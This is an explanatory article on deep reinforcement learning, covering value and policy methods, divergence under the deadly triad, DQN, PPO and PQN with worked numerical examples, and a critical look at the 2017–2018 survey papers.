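# Deep Reinforcement Learning: What the Surveys Report and What Deep Networks Made Difficult

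## What is reinforcement learning, and why did it turn to neural networks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns, by trial and error, to choose actions that bring a high total reward. According to the field's best-known textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), two features distinguish it from other kinds of learning. The learner has to discover good actions by trying them, and the reward for an action may arrive only many steps later. In supervised learning, by contrast, the program learns from examples that people have already labelled with correct answers.

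Deep reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning that uses deep neural networks, which are formulas with many layers of simple units and adjustable numbers (weights) on the connections between them. Before the 2010s, researchers mostly used tables of numbers or short lists of hand-chosen measurements. Deep networks let programs learn directly from camera images and video-game screens, though the underlying problem stayed the same.

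### The agent, the environment and the return

The learner is called the agent, and what it acts on is called the environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state *s*, a description of its situation, and picks an action *a*. The environment then returns a reward *r*, a single number, and a new state *s′*. The agent's rule for picking actions is its policy, usually written π. For each state, a policy may specify one action or give each action a probability.

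Sutton and Barto treat anything the agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment, and so does the calculation of the reward, even if it happens inside the robot's computer.

Researchers formalise this loop as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a rule for the reward, and a discount factor (explained below). "Markov" means that the current state contains everything from the past that affects the future. Real tasks often break this condition. For example, a single frame of a video game shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. A more general model, the partially observable Markov decision process, covers cases where the agent receives only a partial observation of the state. Solving it exactly is computationally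 intractable in most cases (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*), so practical methods approximate the solution.

In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office, and its battery is either high or low. On a high battery it can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one; on a low battery it can also recharge. Each can gives a reward of 1, and if the battery dies and someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is −3. The problem has only two states and five state-action pairs, but the robot still cannot simply choose the action with the highest immediate reward, because if it searches on a low battery, it may find a can or two and then need to be rescued.

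The quantity the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones weighted down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17, so the agent does slightly better by taking the shorter route. At γ = 0, only the next reward counts. A value below 1 also keeps the sum of discounted rewards finite in tasks that never end, as long as the rewards are bounded.

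### Values, and one update worked through

Most methods estimate how much return the agent can expect. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state *s* if the agent follows its policy from there. The function Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action *a* and then follows the policy. Q is more convenient for choosing actions because the agent can just take the available action with the largest Q-value. To choose with V alone, it would have to know where each action leads.

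Both functions obey a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The return from now on equals the next reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, and the same must hold for the expectations:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here E stands for the average over everything that chance and the policy might produce. For the best possible policy the equation takes this form, where the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available in the next state:

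Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

If someone knows all the transition probabilities and the state set is small, a computer can solve these equations by dynamic programming, a family of methods from control theory. Usually nobody knows them. Q-learning gets round this by using the agent's own experience, one step at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Suppose the current estimate for an action is 2. The agent takes the action, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state where the best action has an estimated value of 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. The difference between the target and the old estimate, 3.5, is called the temporal-difference error. With a step size α of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target, to 2 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 2.35.

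The 5 in this calculation is also an estimate, and it may be wrong. Updating one estimate towards a target that contains another is called bootstrapping. It allows learning after every step, but an error in one value can spread to others. Monte Carlo methods avoid this by averaging the returns that actually followed each state, but they have to wait until an episode (one complete game, or one trip through a maze) is over.

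The target used the *best* next action, whether or not the agent takes it. This makes Q-learning an off-policy method, meaning it can learn about one policy from data that another policy produced, including old data. An on-policy method learns from the behaviour of the policy it is improving. SARSA, the on-policy counterpart of Q-learning, computes the target from the action the agent takes next. If that action had an estimated value of only 3, the target would be 3.7 and the new estimate 2.17.

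An agent may explore by taking an action it rates lower, because if it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it may never find out that another is better. But if it explores all the time, it never uses what it has learned. A common compromise is to take the top-rated action most of the time and a random one on, say, 5% of steps. Sutton and Barto describe the dilemma as unresolved after decades of mathematical study. It follows from the problem itself, however the agent stores its estimates.

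### Changing the policy directly

A second family of methods adjusts the policy itself. In a policy-gradient method, the policy is a parameterized formula that outputs a probability for each action. The agent follows this policy for a while, and the method then shifts the parameters to make the actions the agent took more probable, in proportion to the return that followed them. The classic version is the REINFORCE rule.

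Policy-gradient estimates are noisy because a lucky episode gives credit to every action in it, including the bad ones. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return from that state. If an action led to a return of 10 where the average is 12, the raw return would make the action more probable, while the difference of −2 makes it less probable. Actor-critic methods learn this baseline. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function trained alongside it. *A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Arulkumaran, Deisenroth and colleagues, 2017) describes a trade-off in which the critic reduces the noise but introduces bias.

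### From tables to learned features

For the can-collecting robot, Q is a table with five entries. A table is impractical when the state is an image. Arulkumaran and colleagues calculate how large it would be for the Atari 2600, a home games console that became a standard test for learning agents. The screen has 210 × 160 pixels, each with three colour values from 0 to 255, and the player has 18 possible actions. The table would therefore need 18 × 256^(3 × 210 × 160) entries, a number with more than 240,000 digits.

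Nearly all of those images are visual noise that no game ever shows, but even the console's internal state, which takes up only 128 bytes of memory, has 2^1024 possible combinations, a number with 309 digits. The table's size is arguably a smaller problem than its inability to generalize. What the agent learns about one screen doesn't carry over to any other, so it would have to learn the value of each screen from scratch, even when two screens differ by a single pixel.

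The older answer was to describe each state by a few features and estimate its value as a weighted sum:

V(s) ≈ w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Learning now adjusts the weights, so whatever the agent learns in one state applies to every state with similar features. This is the simplest form of function approximation, and it can work very well. Sutton and Barto describe a controller, designed by İpek and colleagues in 2008, that learned to schedule requests to a computer's memory chips. It used only six features, which the engineers had picked from a longer list with the help of simulations. In simulated tests on nine programs, it outperformed the best conventional controller by 19% on average, though nobody built it in hardware.

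Arthur Samuel had used the same kind of weighted sum in the 1950s, in a program that learned to play checkers. The most important feature in the sum was the piece advantage, how many pieces the program had relative to its opponent. The program reached a decent amateur level, but it sometimes got worse during long sessions of play against itself, and Samuel had to set its largest weight back to zero. He thought this moved the program out of a local optimum, but Sutton and Barto suggest a different explanation. Samuel's method made the values of successive positions agree with one another but included no reward for winning, so the values could become consistent and still have little to do with who won. If they are right, the problem was in the learning rule, and a better approximator would not have fixed it.

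Hand-picked features require somebody to know what matters. A checkers player can say that pieces matter, but nobody can write down a formula that turns 33,600 coloured pixels into "the ball is about to get past the paddle". A deep network learns such features itself, which Arulkumaran and colleagues regard as the most important property of deep learning. In a convolutional network, the type generally used for images, the early layers apply small filters across the whole picture and come to respond to things like the movement of a ball. Later layers turn these responses into action values. Training sends the temporal-difference error back through all the layers, so the features change to suit the task, unlike those produced by a fixed preprocessing step.

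Using a neural network has two drawbacks. First, an update to a table changes only one entry, but an update to a network changes weights that many states share. Correcting one state's value therefore also shifts the values of others, possibly including the next state, whose value was used to compute the target. Linear features have this side effect too, but there the designer chooses which states share a weight, while in a network the sharing is learned during training. Combining function approximation with bootstrapping and off-policy learning, known as the deadly triad, can even make the estimates grow without limit. Second, a network is harder to interpret. Samuel could look at the weight on piece advantage and know what it was for, but a single weight deep inside a network has no meaning that anyone can read off.

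| | Table | Linear features | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What learning adjusts | One number per state and action | One weight per feature | The weights of all layers |
| Where the features come from | None needed | A human designer | Training |
| What one update changes | A single entry | The values of all states that share the active features | The values of many states, in ways that are hard to foresee |
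| What a person can read from it | The value of each state | The importance of each feature | Very little, directly |

### TD-Gammon

Reinforcement learning used neural networks well before the 2010s. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, used one to play backgammon, which has 30 pieces, 24 points on the board and far too many positions to store in a table. His program, TD-Gammon, fed a description of the board into a network with 198 inputs, and the network estimated the probability of winning. The first version had a single layer of 40 units between input and output.

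The program learned by playing both sides. For each roll of the dice, it scored the 20 or so possible moves and took the one that led to the highest-rated position. The learning rule then shifted the estimate for the earlier position towards the estimate for the new one, which is bootstrapping again. The only reward came with a win. The weights started out random, so the first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves until one side won almost by accident. Play improved rapidly after a few dozen games, and after about 300,000 the program matched the best backgammon software of its day, including Tesauro's own Neurogammon, which had learned from experts' moves and used specially designed features.

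Tesauro then put the expert features back in and kept the self-play. This version lost to leading human players by 13 points over 51 games. A later one, with more training and a short search through possible replies, lost by a single point over 40 games, and its successor won by 6 points over 20. Twenty games with dice are weak evidence of who is stronger. Tesauro later gathered better evidence by analyzing individual decisions, and found that the final version had a "lopsided advantage" over top humans in moving the pieces. Expert players also changed how they played certain opening positions after studying the program's choices. However, the versions that rivalled the best humans relied on hand-made features and search as well as learning.

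TD-Gammon's success was not soon repeated. Arulkumaran and colleagues judge that reinforcement learning remained limited to fairly low-dimensional problems before the deep-learning era. They credit the Atari-playing agent DQN, which came some two decades after TD-Gammon, with the first convincing demonstration of learning from raw, high-dimensional input. Backgammon may have been an unusually easy test. The board shows the whole state of the game, and the dice force the program into varied positions even if it always takes its top-rated move, so it has much less need to explore deliberately than it would in other tasks.

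Tesauro and colleagues adapted the method to decide how much IBM's Watson system should bet in the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, which Watson won against human champions in 2011. Self-play was of little use because Watson played so differently from any human contestant and because contestants cannot see how confident their opponents are. The team had to build statistical models of human players for the program to practise against, and to design the input features by hand. In simulation, the learned betting strategy, together with live estimates of Watson's accuracy in each category, raised its win rate from 61% to 67%.

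Before deep networks arrived, reinforcement learning had a working theory, a few striking successes and some problems. Since then, researchers have reported that deep agents train unstably, that their results are hard to reproduce, that their networks can stop learning, that their skills fail outside the conditions they trained in, that nobody can interpret their policies, and that they exploit flaws in their rewards. For each problem, we have to ask whether deep networks introduced it, made it worse or inherited it.

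## Why can learning with neural networks diverge, and what made it work?

Value estimates can diverge, meaning they grow without limit, even when the model has only one weight. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed this in 1997 with an example that *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses to explain the problem.

### Two states and one weight

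The example has two states, and the first leads to the second. Every reward is 0, so the true value of both states is 0. The estimated value of a state is a weight *w* times a single feature, which equals 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. The estimates are therefore *w* and 2*w*, and both are correct when *w* = 0.

Now suppose that learning updates only the first state. Its target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, 0 + γ × 2w, and its current estimate is *w*. With a step size α, the change in the weight is

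Δw = α(2γw − w) = α(2γ − 1)w

For any discount factor above 0.5, the bracket is positive, so *w* moves away from 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, each update multiplies *w* by 1.08. A weight of 1 becomes 2.16 after ten updates and about 2,200 after 100. A smaller step size only slows this growth. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but the target depends on the same weight and moves away faster.

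If the second state leads back to itself, updating it shrinks *w*. Its target is 1.8w and its estimate is 2w, so the error is −0.2w, and multiplying by the feature (2) and the step size gives a 4% decrease in *w*. An agent that learns on-policy passes through the first state once and then stays in the second, so updates that shrink *w* far outnumber those that increase it, and *w* goes to 0. But if both states get the same number of updates, *w* still grows by about 3.7% per pair of updates. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) works through a case with the same transitions and a discount factor of 0.99, and describes the correct answer as a repelling equilibrium, meaning that a weight of exactly 0 stays there but any other weight moves further away.

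Divergence in this example depends on all three parts of the deadly triad. With a table instead of a shared weight, the update would move the first value towards 0.9 times the second and leave the second unchanged. Without bootstrapping, the target would be the actual return, 0, and each update would shrink *w* by 10%. On-policy learning would also make the missing updates to the second state.

Leemon Baird had published a larger counterexample in 1995, also with linear features. In it, learning diverges when all the states are updated equally often, which would not happen under the agent's own policy. The problem of divergence therefore existed before deep learning and carried over to it.

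TD-Gammon had two parts of the triad, a neural network and bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy, from positions reached by the policy it was evaluating. A position that supplied the target for one update was therefore usually updated next. This probably helped a lot, but it did not guarantee convergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy also constructed a case in which on-policy learning diverges because the approximator is nonlinear, as every useful neural network is.

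### How DQN works

Q-learning with a neural network combines all three elements of the triad. Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q iteration, from 2005, made the combination manageable by keeping the targets fixed during each round of training. The program stored all the transitions it had collected (each one a state, an action, a reward and the next state), used the current network to compute a target for each, and trained the network on the entire set, as in ordinary supervised learning. It computed new targets only after that training was finished. However, each round takes more computation as the data set grows.

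In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind replaced the full passes with small random samples. In 2015 they published an improved version of the agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), in *Nature*.

The program shrinks each screen to 84 × 84 grey pixels and stacks the last four frames, so the input shows which way the ball is moving. A convolutional network turns the stack into one Q-value for each action. The agent acts on these values but occasionally takes a random action to explore. The program stores each transition in a replay memory that holds the last million. After every four actions, it draws 32 stored transitions at random and trains the network on them, so each transition is used eight times on average.

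Drawing at random matters because successive frames are nearly identical. If the network trained on them in order, it would adjust to the part of the game on the screen and could lose what it had learned about the rest. The network's own behaviour makes this worse. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, describes a loop in which the policy determines the data, the data determine the targets, the targets change the network, and the network changes the policy. A memory that mixes experience from many past policies weakens this loop.

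For each sampled transition, training reduces the squared temporal-difference error:

L(θ) = [r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

Here θ stands for the network's current weights and θ⁻ for an older copy of them, the target network. Training changes only θ. At long intervals (every 2,500 steps in the version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested), the program copies θ into θ⁻, which changes the targets all at once. Between copies, the network trains toward fixed targets, as in neural fitted Q iteration.

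DQN also clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Atari scores vary widely in scale from game to game, and clipping lets the same step size work for all of them, but the agent then can't distinguish a reward of 10 points from one of 100. The 2015 version also limits the error that any single transition contributes.

Mnih and colleagues trained DQN separately on each of 49 games, using the same network design and settings. They scored it on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 is the performance of a professional human games tester, as Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* explains. DQN outperformed the best earlier reinforcement learning methods on 43 games and scored above 75 on 29 of the 49. Later agents surpassed these results long ago.

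The *Nature* paper also reports how DQN performed without experience replay or the target network. In Breakout, it scored about 317 points with both, 241 without the target network, 10 without replay and 3 without either. Replay clearly mattered more in that game. This is slightly odd given the triad, because replay makes learning *more* off-policy. Most of the stored transitions come from the agent's earlier policies.

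The target network doesn't remove the danger either. In the two-state example, suppose that only the first state gets updates and that the target network copies *w* every 100 updates. Between copies, *w* moves towards a fixed target of 1.8 times the value it had at the last copy, and practically reaches it. After 100 updates, *w* has grown 1.8-fold instead of 2,200-fold. It still diverges, but it needs about 1,300 updates to grow as much as it did in 100 without the target network.

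### Overestimated values

The maximum in the Q-learning target can also make value estimates too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently too high or too low by 1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so the maximum is 0.5 on average even though neither estimate is biased. With ten actions, the average is almost 1. Bootstrapping passes this excess on to earlier states.

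Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning as a remedy for overestimation in 2010. It keeps two sets of estimates, using one to choose the best next action and the other to estimate that action's value. If the errors in the two sets are independent, an action chosen because the first set overestimated it is no more likely to be overestimated by the second. He developed the method for tables, so overestimation, too, is older than deep networks.

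DQN already has a second set of estimates, from its target network. Double DQN, from 2016, uses the current network to select the action and the target network to estimate that action's value. Suppose the current network rates two actions at 5 and 4, while the target network rates them at 3.8 and 4.6. DQN would use 4.6, the target network's maximum, while Double DQN uses 3.8, the target network's value for the action that the current network rates higher. Because the target network is an older copy of the current one, their errors are not independent, so the method reduces the bias without eliminating it.

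### How often does deep Q-learning actually diverge?

In 2018 van Hasselt and colleagues asked why DQN works at all, given that it contains the whole triad. They trained many variants of it and changed the strength of each part. To reduce bootstrapping, they added up the rewards of 1, 3 or 10 steps before using an estimate. To vary the function approximation, they used four sizes of network. To make the data more off-policy, they used prioritised replay, which draws transitions with large errors more often, at several strengths and with or without a correction for the uneven sampling. They also compared four ways of computing the bootstrap target:

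| Method | Network that chooses the next action | Network that supplies its value |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Current | Current |
| Target Q-learning | Older copy | Older copy |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Older copy | Current |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Older copy |

Inverse double Q-learning, which no one would normally use, corrects for overestimation but bootstraps on the network that is changing. The effect of overestimation can therefore be separated from the effect of bootstrapping on a changing network.

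These choices gave 336 settings. The team ran each setting three times on each of 57 Atari games, for more than 57,000 runs, and tracked the largest value estimate in each run. Because rewards were clipped to at most 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The team called any estimate above 100 "soft divergence".

Soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs with plain Q-learning and 33% of those with inverse double Q-learning. The two methods that take values from the older copy were the most stable. In these experiments, a separate network for the values helped more than the correction for overestimation, though both helped. No run diverged without bound, and estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. But the test for unbounded divergence was loose, since a run failed it only if its estimates grew too large for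 the computer to represent.

The two-state example can behave in the same way, and one extra adjustable number is enough to make it recover. If the value is *w*(feature + *u*) instead of *w* × feature, and learning adjusts both *w* and *u*, the estimates at first seem to diverge and then settle at 0. The millions of weights in a deep network may have a similar effect, but the paper offers the example only as a parallel and doesn't prove this.

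Two parts of the triad affected divergence as expected. With plain Q-learning, 94% of runs soft-diverged when they bootstrapped after one step, and 21% when they bootstrapped after ten. Strong prioritisation raised the soft-divergence rate from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.

Van Hasselt and colleagues had predicted that larger networks would be more stable, because a network with enough capacity could store values almost separately, like a table. They found the opposite for plain Q-learning, which soft-diverged in 53% of runs with small networks and 67% with larger ones. With double Q-learning, the rate stayed near 10% at every size. The larger networks nevertheless played better. All the networks were small by current standards, with at most 512 units in the last hidden layer, and each run lasted about 20 million frames, a tenth of the usual length.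 It isn't clear whether the results hold for larger networks or longer runs.

Runs with impossible value estimates generally scored worse, but in some the estimates reached about 1,000 and the agent still played reasonably well. A Q-learning agent chooses actions by the order of their values, so inflating all of them equally doesn't change its choice. The best single setting in the study even used plain Q-learning, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

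### Limiting the change in the policy

Policy-gradient methods avoid much of this trouble because they don't need to learn off-policy. After an action *a* in state *s*, the REINFORCE rule changes the policy's weights by

Δθ = α(G − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

G is the return that followed the action, and b is the baseline. The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more probable. REINFORCE uses complete returns, so it doesn't bootstrap either. Actor-critic methods usually bootstrap, but their critic learns the value of the policy that is collecting the data.

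It is difficult to choose how far each update should move the weights. In supervised learning, later updates can repair a bad one because the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, a bad update produces a bad policy, which then collects the next batch of data. If that policy never reaches any rewards, the new data may contain little to learn from. Very small steps are safe but slow, and the right size is hard to guess because the same change in the weights may alter the action probabilities drastically at one point in training and hardly at all at another.

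John Schulman and colleagues therefore limited the change in the probabilities themselves. Their trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), from 2015, collects data with the old policy and then looks for a new one that maximises

E[ρA], subject to E[KL(π_old, π_new)] ≤ δ

The ratio ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability. The advantage A replaces G − b in the REINFORCE rule. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ. With δ = 0.01, a policy that chose between two actions with equal probability could shift to about 57% and 43% in one update. Schulman and colleagues proved that a stricter version of this method never makes the policy worse, but the practical algorithm relies on approximations and needs fairly complicated calculations to enforce the constraint.

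Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues published in 2017, replaces the constraint with a simpler objective:

E[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)]

The clip function cuts off the ratio ρ at 0.8 and 1.2 for the usual ε of 0.2. Suppose an action had a probability of 0.25 under the old policy and an advantage A of 2. If the new policy raises the probability to 0.30, ρ is 1.2 and the objective for this action is 2.4. At a probability of 0.35, ρA would be 2.8, but the clipped term stays at 2.4. The objective is the minimum of the two, so raising the probability above 0.30 does not increase it.

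With an advantage of −2, making the action less probable likewise stops improving the objective once its probability falls to 0.20. If other updates have instead raised the probability of this bad action to 0.35, ρA is −2.8 and the clipped term is −2.4. The minimum is −2.8, which still changes with the probability, so training still lowers it. The formula takes the minimum because clipping alone would prevent this correction.

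PPO makes several passes over each batch of data and then discards it. During those passes the data become slightly off-policy, which the ratio partly corrects. Clipping removes the incentive to change an action's probability further but doesn't prevent the change, because actions share weights and an update for one can change the probability of another. PPO became the default for many practitioners, but Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) point out in *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* that it has no proof of convergence with neural networks and needs extensive tuning and extra implementation tricks.

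### Q-learning without replay or a target network

Gallici and colleagues returned to Q-learning and asked whether it could do without DQN's two devices. Their analysis makes the cause of divergence more precise. Imagine a small change to the weights that alters the value of the current state by *b* and the value of the next state by *a*. Off-policy learning is at risk of instability if the average of

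γab − b²

is positive for some direction of change. In the two-state example with only the first state updated, *b* is 1 and *a* is 2, so the expression is 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8, the same factor as in the derivation above. On-policy data keep the average of a² from exceeding the average of b², which makes the expression negative. With off-policy data, *a* can be arbitrarily large. Nonlinear approximators add a second term, which is always zero for linear features. To this extent, neural networks did bring a source of instability of their own.

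Gallici and colleagues analyse layer normalisation as a remedy. This standard component of neural networks rescales the outputs of a layer. If four units output 2, 4, 6 and 8, it subtracts the mean (5) and divides by the standard deviation (about 2.24), which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Outputs ten times as large would give the same four numbers. The problem in the example arose because one state had much larger features than another, which layer normalisation prevents.

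Whatever the value of *b*, the expression above can't exceed γ²a²/4, and normalisation limits *a*, so a mild penalty on large weights can cancel whatever remains positive. The nonlinear term shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider. Together these results prove that with normalisation, the penalty and a sufficiently wide layer, learning converges even on off-policy data. The theorem assumes that step sizes decrease suitably and that weights stay within fixed bounds. It guarantees that the values will settle, but not that they will be accurate. A large penalty would also make them settle, but near zero, where they would be useless.

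Combining normalisation with the penalty also kept learning stable in practice on Baird's counterexample, a problem theorists designed to make learning diverge. Most of the stability came from normalisation, and the penalty alone made little difference.

Gallici and colleagues built an agent, PQN, on this analysis. It plays many copies of a game in parallel and trains on the fresh data. Because the games are at different points, they provide the variety that DQN gets from its replay memory. The data also come from the current exploration policy rather than from a million old transitions. PQN's targets mix returns over several steps, which reduces bootstrapping. PQN is still off-policy, as all Q-learning is, but it weakens all three parts of the triad.

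PQN scored higher than PPO on a selection of ten Atari games and trained in about 1 hour instead of 2.5. On the full set of 57 games, it reached human level in 40 and did worst where rewards are hard to find by random exploration. With 100 million extra frames, it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complex descendant of DQN that needs about three days of training per game. These Atari results are based on three runs per game.

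Adding a conventional replay memory of a million transitions to PQN left the final score unchanged and made training about six times slower. Replay is apparently just one way to get varied data, although it had seemed indispensable in the 2015 results for Breakout. Parallel play is another, but it requires a simulator that can run many copies of the task, so it isn't an option for a single robot. Other agents have since built on PQN, including the one in *Hadamax Encoding* (2025), which changes the layers that process the image.

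### Value learning as classification

All the value-based agents described so far reduce the squared error between an estimate and a target. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) kept bootstrapping and the target network but changed this loss. Its network divides the range of possible values into intervals and outputs a probability for each, as if it were classifying the state. The estimated value is the average of the intervals' midpoints, weighted by these probabilities.

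Training such a network requires converting the target from a single number into a set of probabilities. The simplest exact way is to split the probability between the two nearest midpoints, so a target of 5.5 puts half on 5 and half on 6. HL-Gauss, the method that worked best, spreads the probability over about six neighbouring intervals in a bell curve. Training then uses cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which penalises the network for giving low probability to intervals where the target has a lot.

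HL-Gauss beat the squared error on a set of 60 Atari games. In another experiment, a single agent learned to play 63 variants of the game Asteroids, with networks of up to 44 million weights. As the networks grew, performance dropped sharply with the squared error but improved slightly with HL-Gauss, even at the largest sizes. In simulated robot manipulation, HL-Gauss raised peak performance by 67%. The paper also reports a gain in chess, where the network learned from a fixed set of positions that a strong chess program had rated. This training involved no bootstrapping, so the result provides little evidence about instability.

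The ablations partly explain the improvement. Giving the network a probability output but keeping the squared error brought no gain, so the cross-entropy loss was essential. Farebrother and colleagues then removed a source of randomness from the Atari games, the 25% chance at each step that the previous action is repeated. Without this randomness, HL-Gauss and the squared error performed about equally, which suggests that much of the advantage on Atari came from handling noisy targets better. HL-Gauss may also help the network learn features that remain useful as the targets change, an ability that networks can gradually lose during training.

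### What theory can't yet explain

More than a decade after DQN, no one has fully explained why its remedies work. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) states that Q-learning with function approximation is still not fully understood and can be unstable even with linear features. Most of the recent proofs concern the linear or tabular case.

*Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) gives exact conditions under which a target network leads to convergence with linear features. Roughly, if repeatedly fitting the weights completely to a frozen target and then copying them converges under Lee's conditions, ordinary training with a target network also converges, provided that the copies are far enough apart and the step size is suitable. The two-state example fails this test because, with equal updates to both states and a discount factor of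 0.9, a complete fit multiplies *w* by 1.08 at every copy. Waiting longer between copies therefore can't help. Target networks can stabilise only some problems, and with a deep network there is no known way to check beforehand whether a given problem is one of them.

Frozen targets may also help for a reason unrelated to the triad. In *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026) found that they help even with tables, which involve no function approximation. The researchers tested different intervals between copies in a small grid world and in Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task for which they used a network. With short intervals, training sometimes failed completely. With medium ones, it progressed quickly and then stopped improving, and with long ones it was slow but successful. For tables, they proved that the interval should grow during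 training. Early on, even a rough target moves the estimates in the right direction, but later the remaining errors are small and noise in the targets can exceed them. DQN's fixed interval is therefore probably not the best choice, though the proof doesn't cover networks.

The recovery that van Hasselt and colleagues observed remains largely unexplained. *A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) mentions results showing that the estimates of linear Q-learning stay bounded under suitable conditions. This resembles what happened in the Atari runs, but it doesn't explain why a deep network's estimates climb to a million and then return to plausible values. It is also unclear why the larger networks in that study were less stable but still played better. The theorem of Gallici and colleagues relies on wide layers for stability, but the two findings don't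 directly conflict because the theorem applies to normalised networks, which van Hasselt and colleagues did not use.

Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that theory in this field often arrives years after the algorithms. Rawat also warns that these algorithms can converge to a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Exploding values are easy to notice, but when training settles down smoothly, testing the policy may be the only way to find out whether it is any good.

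## What do the surveys of deep reinforcement learning report?

By the end of 2018, almost four years after DQN appeared in *Nature*, researchers had written several general surveys of deep reinforcement learning. These surveys are good evidence of what researchers considered the field's main achievements and problems, but weaker evidence for the achievements themselves, because they summarise published results and rarely include reruns of the experiments.

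### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

Yuxi Li posted the first version of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* in January 2017 and expanded it into 2018. It is a different work from the 2026 introduction with the same title. Li divides the field into six core elements, such as value functions and exploration; six mechanisms, such as memory and transfer learning; and twelve areas of application, from games to healthcare and computer systems. The survey has about 600 references and is more useful as a catalogue of the research than as an explanation of it.

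Near the end of the survey, Li pairs each open issue with the methods that researchers had proposed for it. The issues include the deadly triad, data efficiency, exploration and tasks with no reward function. The list doesn't show how well the methods work, so the dozen or so remedies for the deadly triad could easily make it look like the best-solved problem.

Li acknowledges that deep networks are black boxes and that critics call deep learning "alchemy" because it lacks clear scientific principles. But Li gives only a few references each for interpretability, safe reinforcement learning and continual learning, and leaves these topics for a later version.

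Arulkumaran and colleagues wrote a much shorter survey in 2017 that emphasizes learning from images. They divide the methods into those that learn value functions, those that search for a policy directly, and actor-critic hybrids. The two surveys aren't independent. Arulkumaran and colleagues refer readers to Li for more detail, and Li cites them in a footnote, adding that Li's own overview is more comprehensive and came out much earlier.

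*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) is the longest of the three surveys. Its five authors, from McGill University, Facebook and Google Brain, wrote it for readers who wanted to use the methods. After chapters on value-based, policy-gradient and model-based learning (in which the agent learns to predict its environment and uses the predictions to plan), it has one chapter on generalisation and another on benchmarks.

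Sutton and Barto published the second edition of their textbook the same year. It covers all of reinforcement learning, first with tables and then with function approximation, and treats deep networks as one of several kinds of approximator.

| Work | How it divides the field | Successes it features | Open problems it stresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li (2017, revised into 2018) | Six core elements, six mechanisms, twelve applications | Atari games, Go | Instability, data efficiency, exploration, missing reward functions, few products |
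| Arulkumaran and colleagues (2017) | Value functions, policy search, actor-critic methods | Atari games, Go | Data efficiency, generalisation, interpretability, weak theory |
| François-Lavet and colleagues (2018) | Value-based, policy-gradient and model-based methods | Backgammon, Atari games, Go, poker | Generalisation, fair comparison of methods, limited access to the real environment, reward design |
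| Sutton and Barto (2018) | Tables, then function approximation | Case studies from checkers and backgammon to Atari games and Go | Step-by-step learning with networks, learned features, planning with learned models, safety |

### Checking the success stories

The same few successes appear in every survey. Arulkumaran and colleagues single out DQN and AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that defeated a human world champion at Go. They describe AlphaGo as a hybrid because it combined a traditional search algorithm with networks trained partly on labelled examples and partly by reinforcement learning. Some of the details in these stories don't match the original work, though repetition makes them look well established.

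Arulkumaran and colleagues write that DQN played "a range" of Atari games at a superhuman level. François-Lavet and colleagues, citing the 2015 *Nature* paper, write that deep agents had reached that level on most Atari games. The paper doesn't support superhuman play on most games, because DQN passed 75% of the human tester's level on only 29 of 49, and even that threshold is below human performance. Later agents scored well above humans, so the claim is more accurate now.

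François-Lavet and colleagues list five programs as successes of deep reinforcement learning, but two of them are doubtful examples. TD-Gammon used a small network that was hardly deep. Libratus, which beat professional poker players in 2017, had no neural network. It computed its strategy with counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm that plays against itself and shifts towards the moves that would have done better. DeepStack, the other poker program on the list, did use deep networks.

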